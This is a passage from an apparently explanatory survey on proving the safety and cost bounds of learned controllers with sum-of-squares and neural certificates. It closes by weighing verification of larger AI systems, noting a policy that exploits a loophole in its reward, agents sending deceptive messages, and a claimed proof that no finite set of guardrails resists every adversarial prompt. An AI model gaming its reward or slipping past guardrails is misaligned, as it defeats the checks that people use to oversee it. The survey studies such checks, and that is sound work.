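In this example, every trajectory converges to zero and ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² is a Lyapunov function, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that no polynomial is one on the whole plane. Yarbrough and colleagues trained and certified a network with two layers of eight neurons in 8.3 seconds, on the square with both variables between −10 and 10. Peet proved in 2009 that exponentially stable systems with smooth enough dynamics do have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions such as this square, which weakens the example as an argument against polynomials.

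### Random disturbances

When noise affects the next state x⁺, V can rise on some steps even under a good policy, so the condition applies to its average. A neural supermartingale is a network V ≥ 0 whose expected next value is no higher than its present one. Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger used such networks in 2022 to verify learned policies. If

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − η

everywhere outside a target set, for some η > 0, the system reaches the target with probability one, in at most V(x₀)/η steps on average. Replacing η with the running cost makes V an upper bound on the expected cost of getting there.

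The same condition with η = 0 bounds the probability of failure. If V is at most 1 at the start and at least 20 on the unsafe set, the system enters the unsafe set with probability at most 5 per cent. Lechner and co-authors checked the condition on a grid of states and used a Lipschitz constant to extend the result to the states in between. They also had to bound an average over the noise at each grid point. Their test systems had only two state variables.

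### Kernel sums of squares

In *Infinite-Dimensional Sums-of-Squares for Optimal Control*, Berthier, Carpentier and colleagues (2021) keep the convex search for a subsolution but write its residual as a sum of squares of functions more general than polynomials. They specify these functions through a kernel, a formula k(y,y′) for the similarity of two points. The family of functions can be infinite, but the programme needs only the kernel's values at the sampled points.

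Dropping polynomials removes the gap between "nonnegative" and "sum of squares" for an important class of problems. The residual of V* is exactly a sum of squares, with one square per input, if the input enters the dynamics linearly, the running cost is strongly convex in the input, the problem data and V* are smooth enough, and the best input lies strictly inside its limits. For a running cost Q(x) + u², the residual is (u − u*(x))², where u* is the optimal controller, which is a square even if u* is not a polynomial.

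Berthier and colleagues tested the method on a point mass with two state variables, for which V* is known. With 8,000 sampled combinations of time, state and input, solving the problem took a few minutes on a laptop. The method used the samples better than a linear programme that only required the residual to be nonnegative at each one. But they chose the kernel knowing the form of V*. *Sampling-Based Global Optimal Control and Estimation via Semidefinite Programming* (2025) reports that a badly calibrated kernel gives poor solutions. In *Kernel-Based LMI Approaches to Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation and Nonlinear Optimal Control*, however, a kernel that could not represent V* gave an excess cost of at most 13.5 per cent on a one-dimensional test.

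Berthier and colleagues enforce the sum-of-squares equation only at the samples, so their solution is not yet a certified lower bound. An engineer could use a verifier to bound the residual everywhere, then shift the solution down accordingly. This would combine a convex search with a proof, though the proof would get harder as the dimension grows, as Liu's does.

### A subsolution from an easier problem

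The lower bound for the 118-node power grid involved no search at all. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* considers systems with random noise, an input that enters linearly, and a quadratic input cost. It adds a fictitious input v that can push in every direction in which noise acts, and makes pushing cheaper where the noise is stronger. With the right prices, the substitution J = −λ ln ψ turns the HJB equation of this easier problem into a linear one. Its solution is an average over runs without any control,

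ψ(x,t) = E[exp(−(running cost + terminal cost)/λ)],

where both costs leave out the input cost. The residual of J in the original problem is exactly ½|v|², which is never negative. J is therefore a subsolution by construction, with no inequality left to verify.

Simulation can estimate ψ at one starting state without discretizing the state space, so the method can handle the power network model's 236 state variables, an angle and a frequency for each node. In the hardest case, however, the estimated lower bound was about 0.025, while the bound that 2,048 runs could guarantee with 95 per cent confidence was only 0.0006.

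The method requires noise in every direction the real controller can push, and the direction with the least noise limits λ. Extra actuators can therefore loosen the bound. On a 39-node grid with unequal noise, extending control from one generator to all ten reduced the controller's cost from 0.083 to 0.079 but lowered the bound from 0.078 to 0.053.

### Losing convexity and convergence

The set of subsolutions is convex however they are represented. But a network's output depends nonlinearly on its hidden-layer weights, so training those weights is not a convex problem and can stall far from the best solution. A failed run could mean that the network is too small, that the training went wrong, or that no certificate exists. An infeasible sum-of-squares programme at least rules out certificates of the degree tried, up to numerical error. Liu's least-squares training avoids much of this problem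 by fitting only the output layer, but it depends on the hidden units being suitable.

Neural methods also lack a counterpart to the L1 theorem. Results such as *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) concern what networks can represent, not what training will find. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) shows, under compactness assumptions, that the solution error vanishes if the residual does, but training is not guaranteed to make the residual vanish. Raising the degree of a polynomial programme cannot worsen its optimum, whereas in Liu's HJB test, going from 100 to 200 hidden units worsened the certified ε from 0.0013 to 0.0022.

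Kinks remain a problem. Wherever ∇V̂ is zero away from the target, r equals Q and no ε below 1 is possible. If a smooth V̂ for swinging a pendulum upright from any position grows with speed, it must have such a point, because the angle wraps round and the pendulum can go up on either side. Liu's square avoids this point because it stops well short of the hanging position. The lower bound can still hold at such a point, since a subsolution needs a positive residual, but the controller can't be certified there because the proof that it reaches the target requires r < Q.

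## Dispute over scale: size of the programmes and reliability of the solver

An engineer who drops polynomials loses a convex search, so would do it only if the semidefinite programmes were too large to solve or their answers too unreliable. Optimists expect sum-of-squares methods to work for robots of realistic size, because robots have exploitable structure and solvers keep improving. Critics hold that the programmes grow too fast with the number of variables for any solver to keep up.

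### How large the programmes are

A certificate of degree 2d in N variables uses a matrix Q with one row for each monomial of degree at most d, so Q has C(N + d, d) rows. For a bound on the cost of every controller, N is the number of states plus inputs. For a network described exactly, N is the number of states plus neurons; the inputs add no variables because they are weighted sums of neuron values. A finite horizon adds time as one more variable.

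| System | N | d | Rows of Q | Coefficients to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole: 5 states, 1 input | 6 | 4 | 210 | 3,003 |
| Quadrotor: 13 states, 4 inputs | 17 | 4 | 5,985 | 1,081,575 |
| Quadrotor: 13 states, 78 neurons | 91 | 3 | 134,044 | about 988 million |

The cart and pole has five states instead of four because the sine and cosine of the pole's angle replace the angle, which allows polynomial equations. The quadrotor has 13 states instead of 12 because four numbers, rather than three, describe its orientation.

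The last column is the main obstacle. A standard interior-point solver repeatedly factors a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per coefficient. Storing half of this matrix takes about 36 megabytes for the cart and pole and 4.7 terabytes for the quadrotor. A policy with 78 neurons is small. By comparison, the competition quadrotor that CORA verified in 33 seconds has 12 states and 192 neurons, so N would be 204.

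Degree matters as much as dimension. At d = 1, Q has only N + 1 rows, which helps explain how Korda could handle 500 neurons with a quadratic V. At d = 2, the 17-variable quadrotor needs 171 rows. But the L1 theorem doesn't help if the solver can't go beyond a quadratic P.

### Results on robots

In *Approximate Optimal Controller Synthesis for Cart-Poles and Quadrotors via Sums-of-Squares*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023) computed polynomial bounds on the value function for four robotic systems. The control problems had no final time and penalised distance from the target and control effort. For the upper bound W, they started from a known stabilising controller, such as a linear controller clipped at the actuator limits.

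| System | States | Degree of P | Time for P | Degree of W | Time for W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 | 0.04 s | 2 | 0.29 s |
| Cart and pole | 5 | 6 | 540 s | 2 | 6.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 2 | 30 s | 2 | 1,100 s |
| Planar pusher | 6 | 2 | 1,410 s | – | – |

These tasks are difficult. The pendulum's motor supplies at most 1.8 newton metres against a gravity torque of 4.9, so the controller has to swing the pendulum back and forth to raise it. For the cart and pole, the controller derived from P could swing the pole up only once P reached degree 6. That controller succeeded from all 2,500 combinations of cart and pole speed that Yang and colleagues simulated with the pole hanging down. In the pushing task, a finger slides a square block to a target position and may move to another face of the block. Polynomial constraints much like those for a ReLU describe the friction.

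There is less evidence on suboptimality. Yang and colleagues plot the relative gap (W − P)/W on two-dimensional slices of the state space and call the quadrotor's gap small, but they give no figure for the whole region. The pusher has no W and so no certified gap. The lower bounds also assume that optimal trajectories stay where the inequalities hold, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the set of states for which this is true is hard to compute. So a 13-state robot is within reach at degree 2, with bounds that look good where they were plotted, but this does not show that a quadrotor P of degree 6 or 8 is feasible.

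### Ways to shrink the programme

Sparsity offers the largest savings. Suppose 91 variables form a chain of 18 groups of six, each sharing one variable with the next, and no term of the polynomial mixes variables from different groups. At d = 3 the solver can then search for 18 matrices of 84 rows instead of one of 134,044. However, P must have the same structure, and value functions usually don't. The best torque at a robot's shoulder depends on what its wrist is doing, so a sparse P may stay well below V* at every degree. Sparsity is also hard to exploit in networks, since a fully connected layer links each neuron to every neuron in the layer before.

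Symmetry, where it exists, makes the programme smaller without loss. If changing the sign of some variables leaves a polynomial unchanged, its monomials fall into groups and Q splits into one block per group, as the documentation of JuMP, a modelling package for optimisation, explains. For a quartic that is even in each of two variables, a matrix of six rows becomes one block of three rows and three single entries. A pendulum's equations have such a symmetry, because they stay the same when its angle, speed and torque all change sign, but a trained network seldom has it exactly.

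Another option is to replace the eigenvalue condition with a stronger one that takes less computation to test. A matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and finding one takes only a linear programme, but the stronger condition misses some certificates. In Parrilo's example with the free parameter λ, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues for any λ between about 0.77 and 3, but it is diagonally dominant only at λ = 1. If the coefficient of x₁⁴ drops from 2 to 1.9, no λ makes the matrix diagonally dominant, although the polynomial is still a sum of squares. A scaled version of the condition misses fewer certificates but takes somewhat more computation.

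Low-rank solvers keep the eigenvalue condition but write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. With 5,985 rows and ten columns, the unknowns fall from 17.9 million to 59,850. This makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. First-order solvers avoid the large factorisation and rely on operations that graphics processors perform quickly, but their answers are usually less accurate, which makes them harder to turn into proofs.

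Machine learning can help choose the monomials. The polynomial 4x₁⁴ + 12x₁²x₂² + 9x₂⁴ + 1 equals (2x₁² + 3x₂²)² + 1, so three monomials are enough. The full list has six, and a standard geometric rule keeps four. In *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on over 100 million polynomials to predict such short lists. If the prediction fails, their algorithm adds monomials in order of estimated usefulness until it finds a certificate or has tried the full list. A bad prediction wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer. The paper reports speedups of more than a hundredfold and problems with up to 100 variables.

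Those tests used synthetic polynomials, many of which had short certificates by construction. The method also takes a fixed polynomial as input, whereas the search for a subsolution has to find P and its certificate together. The method is better suited to checking a finished P.

When the search is not convex, researchers usually alternate between two groups of unknowns, as Dai and Permenter did. Olucak and Cunis (2026), in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm*, instead update all the unknowns at once by solving a sequence of convex approximations. For a robot arm with 12 links and 24 states, their method took 5,812 seconds to estimate a region of attraction, while the alternating method took 36,668. For a seven-state model of the F/A-18 fighter, their method converged in 52 seconds, and the alternating method had not converged after 100 rounds.

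The arm had 24 states, many more than the quadrotor, but it also had a linear controller and a quadratic approximation of its dynamics. Going from 12 states to 24 multiplied the computation time by almost 200. Olucak and Cunis prove convergence only from starting guesses close enough to a solution, which may be only a local optimum.

### Tighter relaxations for ReLU networks

Bounding a network's output over a box of inputs is simpler than bounding a policy's cost, and researchers have developed semidefinite programmes further for it. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) splits each neuron's input into a positive and a negative part, whose product is zero. The usual relaxation replaces each product of two variables with an entry of a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. A doubly nonnegative relaxation also forbids negative entries, since a product of nonnegative numbers can't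 be negative. This lets a certificate use the product of two nonnegative constraints, as the hand proof for the two-neuron policy did with y₂(y₁ − x).

With the extra condition, the new bound matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases on a network with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, while the usual relaxation left significant gaps. Zhang and colleagues used a low-rank solver with two columns. On test networks with k layers of k neurons, its running time grew much more slowly than the ordinary solver's, which ran out of memory at k = 11.

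The low-rank solution is a valid bound only once solving a second programme has proved it optimal. That programme is as large as the original, so the low-rank method does not yet reduce the computation needed for the proof. All the networks tested had random or constant weights, and none was a controller. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports that existing methods for solving the usual relaxation take roughly cubic time and do not scale to medium-sized networks.

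### Comparison with neural certificates

There seems to be no shared benchmark for bounds on the cost of a neural policy, but there is one for Lyapunov functions. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, gave every tool five minutes per system and judged all candidate functions with the same procedure. SOSTOOLS uses sums of squares to search for polynomials of degree 2, 4 and 6, while ANLC, FOSSIL and LyZNet train neural networks. In SLyM, a language model proposes the function's terms and an optimiser computes their coefficients.

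| Test set | Systems | SOSTOOLS | ANLC | FOSSIL | LyZNet | SLyM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control literature | 109 | 68 | 63 | 50 | 44 | 92 |
| Generated, polynomial | 400 | 174 | 43 | 23 | 9 | 218 |
| Generated, not polynomial | 200 | – | 34 | 49 | 19 | 108 |

Where sums of squares applied, they did better than all three neural tools, and on the generated systems all their successes came within three seconds. This is evidence against the view that neural certificates have already made sums of squares obsolete. It is little evidence about scale, because the generated systems have at most five equations. The success counts also include candidates that passed numerical screening without a full proof.

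SLyM's lead suggests that choosing the right terms is a large part of the difficulty. For one two-state system, a published Lyapunov function has eight terms, but SLyM found one with three, x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², that works on the same region.

### False certificates

A semidefinite solver computes with rounded numbers and returns a matrix that satisfies the equations only approximately, so a reported certificate can be false. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) notes that accuracies of about 10⁻⁸ are typical but not guaranteed.

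Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, gives an example from software verification. A program starts with (x₁,x₂) anywhere in a disc of radius 1.5, then repeatedly sets x₁ to x₁x₂ and x₂ to minus the new x₁. A solver was asked for a polynomial that stays positive throughout, and returned

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

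The solver gave no warning, but the claim is easy to refute by hand. Three passes from (1.06, 1.06) lead to about (−1.59, 1.59), where p is about −2.4.

A margin test can rule out such errors. Suppose Q has n rows and each coefficient of zᵀQz is within ε of its intended value. Spreading these differences over the entries of Q changes each entry by at most ε and lowers no eigenvalue by more than nε. So if the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least nε, the corrected matrix has no negative eigenvalues and the polynomial is exactly a sum of squares. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the required margin nε is about 0.000002 for 210 rows, 0.00006 for 5,985 and 0.0013 for 134,044. The computed smallest eigenvalue also needs a rigorous error bound.

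In Parrilo's example, λ = 3 gives a sum of two squares, but the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the test fails at any ε. At λ = 1 the smallest eigenvalue is 0.319, which is enough to allow for an error of 0.1 in every coefficient. Optimisation tends to produce matrices with a zero eigenvalue, because maximising the integral of P raises P until some inequality becomes an equality. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, showed that proofs of polynomial inequalities generally lead to degenerate programmes, which numerical methods have difficulty solving.

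Small solver errors in a finite-horizon cost bound can be repaired by shifting the bound down, as in the proof of the L1 theorem. If the variables are scaled so that none exceeds 1 in absolute value, and all the returned matrices have no negative eigenvalues, an error of at most ε in each of m coefficients can make the residual negative by at most mε. Subtracting mε(T − t) from P removes this violation, and subtracting a similar constant repairs the condition at the final time. For the quadrotor at d = 4, time is an eighteenth variable and m is 1,562,275, so with ε = 10⁻⁸ the first correction lowers the bound by only 0.016 per unit of time. Stability proofs can't use this repair, because a Lyapunov function has to be exactly zero at the target.

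Alternatively, exact rounding replaces the solver's numbers with nearby fractions, adjusts them until the equations hold exactly, and checks the eigenvalue condition in exact arithmetic. It can fail when Q has no margin, because a small adjustment may create a negative eigenvalue. *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2024) addresses programmes whose only solutions are irrational, so no choice of fractions can work. It instead uses the approximate solution to construct a system of polynomial equations.

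The strictest check uses a proof assistant, a program in which a small trusted kernel verifies every step of a proof. *ValidSDP* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2023) uses a numerical solver to find the certificate and the proof assistant Coq to check it. The check uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions take a lot of computation.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how often certificates from existing tools pass a recheck under the exact mathematical conditions. A tool that trains polynomial networks and checks them with sums of squares had accepted seven certificates, four of which failed. FOSSIL had accepted eight, three of which failed. All four certificates from a tool based on bound propagation passed. A failed recheck leaves a claim unproved but doesn't show that it is false, and some tools were designed for weaker conditions. The samples are tiny, and each tool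 ran only on the systems it supports.

Neural certificates can be wrong for reasons unrelated to semidefinite solvers. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) shows a neural function that passed verification but was not a valid control Lyapunov function. The verifier had skipped a disc of radius 0.1 around the target, the region that Liu treated separately.

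Cao and colleagues also built a system in which a language model proposes certificates and writes proofs for the proof assistant Lean. The system sends other conditions to SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. It verified 81 of 105 stability and safety problems. Of these, 41 had polynomial dynamics. SMT solvers alone could confirm all 41 certificates, in 1.65 seconds on average, while Lean alone confirmed 30, in about 512 seconds each. Of the other 40, SMT solvers confirmed 18 and Lean 34. On problems of this size, checking a polynomial certificate exactly is fast, and finding one is the slow part.

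## Dispute over relevance: unknown dynamics, misspecified rewards and larger AI systems

Even an exactly checked certificate applies only to the equations and the cost that the engineer wrote down. Sceptics object that real machines don't follow those equations, that the cost may leave out the harm that matters, and that the AI systems people worry about most have no such equations.

The running example shows how a valid proof can mislead. Suppose the true dynamics are dx/dt = axu, where a is the strength of the actuator, and the controller always sets u = −1. The engineer believes that a lies between 0.8 and 1.2. For positive x, with s = 1 − t,

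W = x(1 − 0.8s + 0.32s²)

is a supersolution for every a in that range, because its residual is largest at a = 0.8, where it is −0.256xs². From x₀ = 1, W bounds the final state by 0.52, and the true worst case is 0.45. If wear then reduces a to 0.5, the state ends at 0.61. The algebra is still correct, but the bound is false for that machine.

### Fitting real machines into polynomial inequalities

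The standard reply to this objection is to make the inequality hold for every model in a set. The dynamics become f(x,u,d), where d collects everything uncertain and a polynomial inequality q(d) ≥ 0 describes its possible values. To give an upper bound on the policy's cost, W must then satisfy H_W ≤ 0 for all such d, and a multiplier for q restricts the condition to those values. The engineer can treat an unknown constant as a state that never changes, which lets W depend on it. Each uncertain quantity adds a variable to the programme.

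Trigonometric terms need no uncertainty bound if the engineer replaces the angle θ with two variables, p = sin θ and q = cos θ, as in the cart-and-pole model. When the angle changes at rate ω, dp/dt = qω and dq/dt = −pω, and the constraint p² + q² = 1 keeps the two variables consistent. The engineer can instead approximate sin θ by θ − θ³/6, but must then allow for an error of up to |θ|⁵/120, which is about 0.0083 at one radian.

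Contact forces can push but not pull, and they act only when the gap between two bodies is zero. For a force λ and a gap φ, this means λ ≥ 0, φ ≥ 0 and λφ = 0, the same form as the exact description of a ReLU. Hard impacts also make velocities jump. The cost identity then gains a term for the change in P at each jump, so a lower bound needs a P that never falls at an impact, and an upper bound needs a W that never rises. For a bouncing ball, the energy ½v² + 9.8h is constant in flight and doesn't rise at a bounce, so a ball dropped from one metre never gets above one metre, even if we don't know exactly how bouncy it is.

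Delay is harder to handle. In discrete time, storing recent inputs as extra states describes the delay exactly, so a delay of five steps adds 20 variables to a quadrotor with four inputs. In continuous time, the future depends on an entire interval of the past, which no finite list of variables can represent. A bound on the state's speed avoids this problem. Suppose the policy u = −x in the running example acts on a reading that is 0.05 time units old. From x₀ = 1 the speed never exceeds 1, so the reading and the input are each off by at most 0.05. The earlier certificate for inputs within 0.05 of −x therefore still applies and bounds the final state by 0.5191.

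Estimation error enters in the same way if it can be bounded. When the policy's output changes by at most L per unit change in its input, an error of ε in the estimated state changes the control input by at most Lε. Often no bound on the estimation error exists, for example when a network estimates position from camera images. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to learn certificates on beliefs, which are probability distributions over the possible states.

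These methods address the objection only as far as the engineer knows the bounds. As with run-time filters, if the bounds are very wide, a certificate may not exist.

### What data can guarantee

Worst-case bounds are especially conservative when large disturbances are possible but rare. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use data to account for this rarity. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the guarantee allows a small probability of failure and a small chance that the guarantee itself is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative.

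Their system moves in discrete steps, x⁺ = f(x,d). They assume that f is known and that the disturbance d always lies in a known, closed and bounded set D. They also assume that the disturbances are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, which gives every part of D a nonzero probability.

They first prove that a system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set S, a set that no disturbance in D can push the system out of. This allows them to split the problem in two. A sum-of-squares programme finds S by searching for a polynomial v that is negative outside the safe region and satisfies

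v(f(x,d)) ≥ γv(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

for every safe state x and every d in D. S is the set where v ≥ 0. This step uses no data, and safety inside S is certain under the assumptions.

The second programme concerns safe states outside S. It looks for a polynomial h that is at most zero outside the safe region and grows by a factor γ > 1 at each step, but it imposes this growth only for M sampled disturbances. If h never exceeds H, it can't keep growing. A system that starts with h ≥ β and obeys the growth condition must therefore reach S within K steps, where K is the whole part of log_γ(H/β), plus one. The required sample size is

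M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

where m is the number of coefficients in h. With confidence at least 1 − δ, the system then stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K.

A degree-4 polynomial in two variables has up to 15 coefficients. For ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 1,528 samples, but at K = 15 the guaranteed probability of safety is only 0.63. Raising that probability to 0.999 would take about 690,000 samples, each adding its own sum-of-squares condition to the programme.

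Wu and colleagues tested nine systems with up to six dimensions. The table gives the share of the safe region they could certify in three of those systems, averaged over three runs.

| System | Robust invariant set | Safe with probability at least 0.8 | At least 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, disturbance grows with distance | 10% | 43% | 74% | 247 s |
| Predator and prey, two variables | 67% | 89% | 92% | 621 s |
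| Six variables | 6.5% | 19% | 73% | 519 s |

The gain in the first system is large because its disturbance is typically about 0.07 but can reach 1, and a worst-case method has to allow for a disturbance of 1 at every step. An earlier method for unknown distributions certified almost the whole region, but its guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and falls below 5 per cent after 100 steps.

The confidence level describes the sampling procedure. If 1,000 engineers each drew their own sample with δ = 0.001, on average at most one would accept a false certificate, and that engineer's results might look normal. The independence assumption is the most likely to fail in practice. A gust of wind lasts for many control steps, so one large disturbance makes another likely, and the product (1 − ε)^K no longer applies.

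The semidefinite version also requires f to be polynomial, so a neural policy would have to be represented by one of the descriptions already discussed, such as a polynomial plus an error interval. That error depends on the state rather than chance, so the inequalities would have to hold for its worst case, even where they are checked only on samples of the other disturbances.

Some methods don't require equations for the system's dynamics. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) fits linear barrier functions to sampled trajectories of a trained policy and attaches a confidence level to them. That confidence level applies to the conditions that produced the trajectories. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists as an open problem the question of when a learned certificate stays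 valid after those conditions change.

### The training reward and the safety cost

The second part of the objection is that the cost may not capture the intended goal. Suppose a warehouse robot's training cost is its delivery time in seconds. A certificate that V^π ≤ 30 proves that the robot delivers quickly but doesn't rule out collisions, because collisions don't appear in the cost.

If the designers add a penalty of 100 per collision and every other term is nonnegative, a total of at most 30 rules out any collision. With random disturbances, an expected total of at most 30 limits the probability of a collision to 30 per cent. But if the designers also subtract 200 for each completed delivery, the robot can collide, deliver and still end far below 30, so the same bound proves nothing about safety.

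An engineer can avoid depending on the training reward by certifying a separate safety cost, or a barrier around the states to avoid. The inequalities then contain the dynamics, the policy's final weights and the safety condition, but not the reward. A valid certificate therefore applies whether the policy was trained by imitation, on a well-designed reward or on a poorly designed one. Even a policy that has found a loophole in its reward can't violate the certified condition as long as the model of the dynamics is accurate.

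The safety condition can be wrong too. A robot that provably stays a metre away from people may still park in front of a fire exit. However, a condition such as "stay out of this set" is usually much easier to write down and inspect than a reward that captures everything the designer wants. This advantage is greatest for machines with only a few, well-understood ways to cause harm.

### Why a learned critic is not a certificate

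A certificate must satisfy an inequality at every state in a region. Many training algorithms already produce a critic, which estimates the policy value and would be a convenient certificate if it met this requirement. But training is designed to reduce the critic's average squared error in V(x) = c + γV(x⁺) over the states in the training data, and a small average error guarantees neither the sign of the error nor its size at states missing from the data.

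A learned value function may not prove stability even if it is exact. If the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.02x, the cost is x² and the discount factor is 0.9, the exact value function is about 15.7x². It is finite everywhere, although the state grows without limit, because discounting shrinks future costs faster than they grow. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) address this by adding a second trained network to the value function and requiring the sum to satisfy a generalised Lyapunov condition. They used this method to certify policies on standard simulated control tasks.

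With a suitable reward, the exact value function becomes a barrier function for safety. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) give a reward of 1 for every safe step and end the run at the first unsafe one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a state from which the system can stay safe forever has an optimal value of 100. If every other state leads to failure within ten steps whatever the controller does, those states have optimal values of at most 9.6. Subtracting any threshold R between these two numbers from the optimal value function V* gives a function that is nonnegative exactly on the states that can stay safe.

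If R is near the middle of the gap, a critic whose error stays below about 45 at every state still separates the two groups, and some input keeps the system on the safe side. Tan and colleagues tested a stricter condition, with R = 50, under which h = V − R may fall by at most a tenth per step. Their theorem then allows an error of only 2.6 at every state, and nobody can confirm from training results that the critic meets this bound.

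They trained critics to balance a simulated pole on a cart and checked the barrier conditions at sampled states. An ordinary critic satisfied them at 48 per cent of the states, although its policy earned 493 out of a possible 500 points. Limiting the critic's output to between 0 and 100 raised the share to 75 per cent, and also training it to output zero at unsafe states raised the share to nearly 100 per cent. The usual measures of training success did not reveal these differences. When the critics were used to filter random inputs, some runs failed even with the best critic.

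Tan and colleagues call their check statistical evidence, and point out that no proof is possible while the dynamics remain a black box. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes how the approach has since been extended to high-dimensional systems with unknown dynamics. It also explains that, without discounting, the equation for the safety value function has no contraction property, so repeated updates need not converge to the right solution. Discounting restores convergence in principle, but a neural approximation still has errors. A critic can provide a good first guess for a verifier of the kind Liu used, but the verifier then has to check the inequalities against known equations.

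### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from robots to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes that developers build such systems around three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In a sum-of-squares certificate, the dynamics f serve as the world model, the safety cost as the specification, and the semidefinite programme as the verifier.

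The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue the idea. The programme has £59 million in funding and nine teams working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The original plan was to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

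The plan changed in May 2026. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. It is due to finish at the end of 2027. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites further applications in quarterly rounds but expects to support only a few.

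Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be achievable. The programme is betting on neural certificates, which AI systems would search for and a small trusted program would check. She also notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specification and the assumptions, which people still have to examine. So in its own thesis the programme accepts much of the sceptics' point about models and goals, and it plans run-time checks of whether observations fit the world model.

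### Impossibility arguments and 123 software libraries

Other critics argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. Their arguments concern AI verification in general, so they would also count against the Safeguarded AI approach. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on results such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. The paper argues that the same obstacle applies when a system modifies itself and when a more capable system does the checking.

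These theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every system. A gatekeeper doesn't need such a method, because it can reject whatever it fails to verify, and developers can design systems to be easy to verify. Korda's undecidability theorem for ReLU controllers likewise rules out only a method that works for every system, and his programme still certified every stable system in his tests.

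*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, because safety guarantees need a complete list of situations and AI is useful precisely where nobody can write one. But a polynomial inequality covers infinitely many states without listing them. The argument is stronger where nobody can say what the states are.

Formal proof can cover large systems when their states and transitions are exact, as in ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines, an average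 of almost 1.5 million per library.

Rice's theorem applies to programs like these, but it did not prevent the proofs. The proofs also weaken the older view that formal verification takes too much expert labour for most real software. They don't settle the question of unknown dynamics, because a processor's instructions have a defined effect on memory and registers, while no comparable definition exists for worn gears or a crowd of pedestrians. They cover only specific security properties of the libraries, not everything the libraries should do or the behaviour of Claude.

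### Language-model agents and continuous monitoring

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as running commands or sending messages. The model's weights define an exact function, but nobody has equations for how the agent's surroundings, which include files, websites and people, respond to a message. Without those equations for the dynamics f, there is no Bellman residual to bound. Nobody has a polynomial that separates deceptive messages from honest ones, either.

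Size is another obstacle. With one variable for each of a billion neuron values, storing half the matrix for a quadratic certificate would take about 4 exabytes. A bigger computer or a better solver might help with that, but wouldn't supply the equations. Sum-of-squares methods therefore can't certify such agents at present. A run-time filter can still restrict an agent's actions on a machine whose dynamics are known.

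Developers of chatbots and agents rely on guardrails, which are rules and classifiers that block forbidden requests. In June 2026 the US standards institute NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that every checker misses some truth.

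The truth in question has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose a checker could verify such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and output that x. But this program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement.

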